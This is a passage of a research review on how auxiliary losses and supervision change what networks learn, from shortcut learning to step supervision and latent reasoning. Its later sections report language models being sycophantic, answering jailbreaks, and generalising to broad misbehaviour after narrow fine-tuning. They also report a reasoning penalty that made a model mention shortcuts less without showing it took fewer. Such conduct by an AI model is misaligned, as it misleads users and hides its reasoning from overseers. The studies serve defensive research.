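The pattern of improvement on HANS supports their conclusion. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on the category of overlap that made up 85% of the counterexamples in training. It rose only from 52.7% to 53.1% on another category, in which the second sentence is an unbroken part of the first. For example, "the actor near the judge left" does not imply "the judge left". If BERT had learned a general procedure for analysing sentences, accuracy would probably have improved on both categories.

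Side tasks may also help partly by speeding up learning. With no side task, BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on misleading examples kept rising until about the tenth. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1% on HANS without side tasks. Adding them did not improve that score, but it raised RoBERTa's PAWS score from 42.6% to 51.7%. Tu and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals, so we can't tell from these results how the networks handled the misleading examples.

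### Mechanisms defined by what a network ignores

Changing the background of a bird picture is a direct way to see whether a network uses the background. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, turned this kind of test into a definition. A network ignores an attribute if changing it does not raise the loss:

L(original data) = average L(data with the attribute set to random values)

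Two networks are mechanistically similar if they ignore the same attributes. This definition depends on which features a network uses, not how it combines them, so clock and pizza networks that add every pair of numbers correctly would count as similar.

The researchers then linked this definition to loss barriers on the straight line between two networks' weights:

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t w₂

They conjecture that if a loss barrier remains on the straight path between two networks after their neurons are aligned, the networks use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their experiments with larger networks support it. Networks with different mechanisms can still have a curved path of low loss between them.

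This matters for fine-tuning, the practice of training an existing network further on new data. In many of the experiments, fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate left the network connected to its starting point by a straight line of low loss, and it still relied on the shortcut. The researchers therefore designed a loss that forces the network away from its old solution:

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_match/K

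L_clean is the ordinary loss on examples without the shortcut, and K is the number of classes. The barrier term is

L_barrier = average over t of |1 − L_shortcut(w(t))|

where L_shortcut(w(t)) is the loss, on examples with the shortcut, of a network partway between the old weights and the new ones. This pushes the loss in between towards 1, which creates a barrier. A barrier alone could lead to any other mechanism, so L_match adds up, over the classes, the squared distance between the average activations for examples with the shortcut and those without it. That favours solutions that ignore the shortcut.

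In one test, networks sorted small photographs into ten classes. In 60% of the training images, the position of a small box revealed the class. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows accuracy on four versions of the test images, averaged over three seeds.

| | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box on a random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
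| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| New last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Barrier and matching losses | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Without boxes, the three methods scored within about four points of each other. But when the box and the photograph conflicted, the network usually followed the box after ordinary fine-tuning or last-layer retraining. The network trained with the new loss ignored the box, and scored about as well as guessing when only the box was informative.

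The poor result for a new last layer doesn't contradict the Waterbirds experiments, because the retraining data were different. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on examples in which the shortcut was present but misleading, so the new layer could learn to discount it. Here the retraining images had no boxes, so the new layer couldn't learn from them how to respond to one. The new loss also had a data advantage, because it used the original images with boxes during fine-tuning and the other methods did not.

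The method did not always succeed either. With 100 classes and boxes in 90% of the training images, the network still identified the class from the box alone 46% of the time. The boxes are artificial, and using the method elsewhere requires examples known to be free of the shortcut.

### Watching a network abandon a shortcut

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) examines the internals of small Transformers as they learn a shortcut and, in some cases, later stop using it. The networks had to determine whether the sum of five numbers between 0 and 19 was odd. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, and tested the networks on sequences where it was always wrong. They trained 30 seeds per setting and counted a network as successful if it ever got all 2,048 of these test sequences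 right.

| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Making the shortcut more reliable left the smaller networks stuck on it but helped the larger ones. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the larger networks first developed attention heads that ranked the numbers by size and attended most to the largest. Those that succeeded then shifted attention away from the largest number, which by the end of training received 22% of the attention in successful networks and 62% in the others. Ablation and patching showed that by the time a network succeeded, nearly all its heads contributed to correct answers on both kinds of sequence. In these networks, the circuit that produced the answer changed, not just the last layer's weighting of existing features.

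Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut helps because it quickly fits 90% of the examples, which then contribute little to the gradient, so the other 10% can drive learning of the full rule. The shortcut may also be a useful first step, since a network that can tell whether one number is odd has part of what it needs for the sum. But the evidence is correlational, and parity is hard to learn in any case. Balanced data might only have delayed success beyond the 15,000 epochs of training. When the numbers ran only up to 10, all ten of the larger networks succeeded with balanced data.

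The study didn't test group DRO or any other added loss. If a network sometimes has to learn a shortcut before it can learn the full rule, a loss that gives more weight to minority examples from the start could remove a useful stage of training. An experiment could test this by comparing networks trained with group DRO from the first step with networks trained with it only after they have learned the shortcut.

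The results also depend on when the networks are evaluated. With four times as much weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later went back to relying on the shortcut almost as much as before.

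## In large language models, does supervising the reasoning change how answers are produced?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a faulty rule may be visible even though the answer is right. In an example from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a model is asked how many face masks someone uses in two days if they change masks twice on every outing and go out three times a day. The model first multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but its stated reason was the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

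In reinforcement learning, outcome supervision gives this solution full reward, because it checks only the 12. Under process supervision, a careful grader would accept the first step and reject the second. If the step reward is the share of correct steps, it is 1/2 here. Researchers can combine the two rewards as

R = (1 − λ)R_outcome + λR_process

With λ = 0.5, this solution earns 0.75, and one with a sensible second step earns 1. With λ = 0, both earn 1. The step reward therefore differs between solutions that earn the same outcome reward, so it could in principle select a different mechanism.

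Some step rewards can affect only how fast the model learns. In potential-based shaping, the reward for each step is the change in a score that measures the solution's progress. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If every finished solution has the same final score, they all receive the same total, so the best solutions remain the best. Other step rewards can change which solutions are best. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximising a step reward preserves the best outcome if and only if every action that is best by the step reward is also best by the outcome. A reward for the share of correct steps could violate this condition, for example if a solution that stops early scores as well as one that reaches the answer.

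### Better steps from the same solver

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school-level word problems. For outcome supervision, the model generated solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, the model produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. People then checked the steps in solutions with correct answers.

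| Solver trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

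The kind of supervision made little difference to the answers but a larger difference to the reasoning steps. The figures for the steps are noisy because the graders often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both graders found one, and 31.7% if one grader was enough.

The three rows for human-written steps all use the same solver. Choosing among its solutions with a step reward model instead of a majority vote cut the rate of faulty steps from 11.4% to 3.5%. The solver's weights did not change, so the written steps can improve without any change in how the solver works.

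The outcome reward model was also fairly accurate at scoring steps. Its training labels depended only on the final answer, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with those labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Training a solver on this model's scores instead of on correct answers alone reduced faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%.

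Whether outcome labels teach a network to judge steps also seems to depend on the network. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved at judging both answers and steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging answers but later got worse at judging steps. The paper suggests that the weaker model learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution ends up wrong. This explanation of the scores is plausible, but the scores don't identify the shortcut.

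Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied only the ranking of solutions. They kept the solver fixed and trained reward models based on GPT-4, using 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When the step reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

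The two large reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions. Step labels again worked better, at every amount of data, which is causal evidence that they improve a ranker. The ranker can only score a solution through its judgements of individual steps, much as in a concept bottleneck, because the score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. For example, steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.081. The exam results are evidence that the ranker works on less familiar problems, but they don't show how the solver produces its answers.

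Uesato and colleagues tested their solvers on less familiar problems, from a pre-algebra collection. Every solver got 60 to 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

### Rewarding the calculations

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the solver itself with both kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the same set of word problems and varied λ. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and the validity of the written reasoning on 45.

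| Weight on steps (λ) | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |

The model trained only on steps gave the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. These detailed results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes that model's steps as more valid. The gap is between 10 and 18 valid solutions on 45 problems (22% and 40%), so it could be partly chance.

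This may be partly because the reward compared only the numbers in each calculation with those in a reference solution. The face-mask solution would probably earn the full reward, since 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are the right calculations. Solutions from the model trained only on steps also differed more in length from the reference, and sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves.

The ten-point difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. A reward for every step gives a weak model something to learn from even when it never reaches the answer. All the models trained for 580 updates, so the model trained on outcomes might have caught up with more training. The figures also seem to come from one run per setting, so chance may explain why accuracy was lower at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 0. Palandye and colleagues did not examine the models' activations or test them on another kind of problem.

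### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model that writes its steps before its answer can read those steps back, so the text is part of the computation. But the model can also work towards the answer in its activations, without using the written steps. Uesato and colleagues note that written reasoning does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. Rewarding the steps trains the model to write steps that a grader accepts but, like the depth target in the bracket task, doesn't directly train it to use them to answer.

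Researchers can test this by editing a written step, such as changing "6 masks a day" to "5 masks a day", and letting the model continue. If the answer changes from 12 to 10, it depends on the written step, but if it stays at 12, the model got it some other way. Comparing how often the answer follows the edit after each kind of training would show whether step supervision strengthened this dependence. It wouldn't show how the model computes 3 × 2.

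Training on written reasoning can even weaken the link between that reasoning and the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a penalty that was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, but the report does not show that the model took fewer of them.

### Targets for hidden steps

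Some methods, such as implicit chain of thought, do without written reasoning steps when the model is in use. In Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, the model takes its own final-layer activations as the next input, in place of a word. Each of these vectors is called a latent step. Latent steps are ordinarily trained only on whether the answer that follows is correct.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added a target for each latent step. During training, a separate decoder has to reproduce the text of written step sₖ from latent step zₖ alone. The loss is

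L = λ₁L_answer − λ₂ Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

where p is the probability that the decoder assigns to the step. Engineers discard the decoder after training. The table shows accuracy on familiar word problems and the average over three less familiar sets, one of which has much larger numbers.

| Model and method | Familiar, no step targets | Familiar, step targets | Less familiar, no step targets | Less familiar, step targets |
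|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 65.2% |

The gains were largest with Coconut. Step targets may help CODI less because it already has an added loss that pulls the model's activations towards those of a model that writes out its steps.

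The targets also prevented a failure that doesn't look like slow learning. When the researchers increased the number of latent steps in Coconut to five, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed to 12.5%. The latent steps had become nearly identical and mostly encoded numbers, with little information about operations such as addition. With step targets, training stayed stable even with eight latent steps.

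This evidence about the latent steps is correlational. Wei and colleagues measured the distances between the steps and decoded their contents, but did not alter the steps to see whether the answer changed. As with the depth probe, successful decoding mainly confirms that the added loss worked.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced individual latent steps with zeros in Coconut and CODI, though not in models trained with SIM-CoT's targets. Zeroing a step changed 10 to 20% of the answers to word problems, or more, in several of the models, but mostly changed fewer than 10% of the answers to common-sense questions. So some answers depend on individual latent steps, although a vector of zeros is unlike anything that occurs in training and may simply disrupt the model.

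Li and colleagues also traced how changing one step affected later ones. In models that write out their reasoning, the influence passed mostly from each step to the next. In latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early step to the last one. So even when latent steps decode into an orderly sequence, each step may not depend on the one before it. One could test this in SIM-CoT by replacing a latent step with one from another problem and checking whether the answer changes as the arithmetic requires.

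### Consistency of outputs or of activations

An added loss can also act on how a model processes its prompt, before it writes anything. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two losses meant to make a model ignore misleading cues. One such cue is a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, and a model that goes along with it is called sycophantic.

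The first loss acts on outputs. It trains the model to respond to a prompt with the cue as it had responded to the same prompt without it. The second acts on activations:

L = average over l and t of |h(l, t; prompt with cue) − h₀(l, t; plain prompt)|²

where h is the activation vector at layer l and position t, and h₀ is the original model's. It covers only the closing words that the two prompts share.

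Before using the second loss, the researchers tested the idea with activation patching. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on prompts with a cue, but replaced its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. The result from patching a single layer, 65%, is more informative, because replacing nearly everything the model had computed about the prompt should have a large effect. Both results are causal evidence about the original model, but they don't show what training later changed.

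The two losses reduced sycophancy about equally. To see whether they did so in the same way, Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training the larger Gemma 3 4B. Training on outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training on activations barely reduced the output loss. This is good evidence that the two losses changed the model's internals differently, but it is correlational because the researchers did not patch the trained models. A model trained on outputs might still represent the user's suggestion clearly but not use it in its answer, whereas one trained on activations might barely represent it.

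The difference also appeared in how the models responded to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on outputs and 38.1% after training on activations. The model trained on outputs also answered fewer harmless requests, 75.5% compared with 88.3%. So the two trained models compute different functions, even though tests of sycophancy alone would hardly distinguish them.

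Both losses train the model to copy whatever the original model does with the plain prompt, including its faults. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Africa and Mani found that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can directly test whether an added loss term determines which of two solutions a model learns. Training a chat model on subtly harmful medical advice often makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training data contain only medical questions, so they fit both a narrow rule (give bad medical advice) and a general one (give bad advice about anything).

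Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models tend to learn the general rule. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work as showing that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Penalising changes to unrelated behaviour can produce the narrow solution instead, but the misbehaviour becomes general again after a little more training without the penalty. The two-weight model with a ridge penalty drifts back in the same way.

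In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution without such a penalty. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong run that behaved better on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. So the general solution doesn't seem to result from one particular schedule.

Removal tests can mislead, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

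Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of preventing the general solution. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice.

| Added during training | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Selected safe examples (5%) | 1.5% | 52.4% |

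The penalty on outputs nearly eliminated the general misbehaviour but also weakened the narrow lesson, as one would expect from a penalty computed on the medical training data itself. In another test, the same penalty stopped a model from learning arithmetic with swapped symbols, which ordinary fine-tuning partly taught. The penalty on activations had almost no effect, perhaps because it treats all activation changes alike.

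Adding safe examples, which changes the data instead of the loss, worked best here. Safe examples from other topics directly contradict the general rule. All these scores come from single runs and measure only behaviour, so they show that the narrow and general solutions can be separated but not how the networks differ inside.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, targeted specific internal features of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They first found features that changed when the model became misaligned. They then kept only those for which strengthening the change in the original model made it misbehave more and reversing the change in the misaligned model made it misbehave less.

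For a feature that rises with misalignment, the added penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the original model. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, a strong penalty cut general misbehaviour by 93%, while success at the narrow task fell by only about 4%.

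Among these studies, this is the best causal evidence that an added loss term acted on a mechanism behind the behaviour, because the researchers had chosen the features by intervening on them. However, the general misbehaviour could return despite the penalty when fine-tuning was prolonged. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching to find where in the network it returned, and their evidence is consistent with the network now producing it through other features or layers. If so, the penalty blocked one circuit but only delayed the network from learning the general misbehaviour.

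### Changing the text but not the loss

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, also use the word "auxiliary", but for data. Their models trained only on next-token prediction. The researchers rewrote 36 new documents, including legal opinions and medical case reports, as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers, which they call auxiliary views. In each comparison, models trained on the same number of tokens about the documents.

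In one test, the researchers resumed the original training of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, for 100 steps. A version trained on the documents and nine paraphrases of each correctly answered 37.5% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts. Accuracy rose to 40.3% when auxiliary views replaced some of that text and to 42.3% when they replaced all of it. On questions that required combining facts, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.2% with the mixture and 50.9% with auxiliary views alone. Familiarity with the wording doesn't explain the gains, because the target phrases appeared less often in the auxiliary views than in the originals or the paraphrases.

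The comparison shows that the training data affected the scores, but it does not show that the changes inside the model caused the gains. Compared with repeating the original documents, adding auxiliary views changed the weights more in the middle and final layers and less in a band of layers between them. It also changed the weights less overall than paraphrasing did, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model stored the facts in a more general and compact way. A model with one billion parameters showed neither this pattern across layers nor much benefit from the auxiliary views. That fits their account, but the pattern and the benefit could have separate causes in a larger model, and they did not test whether reversing the weight changes in particular layers removed the gains.
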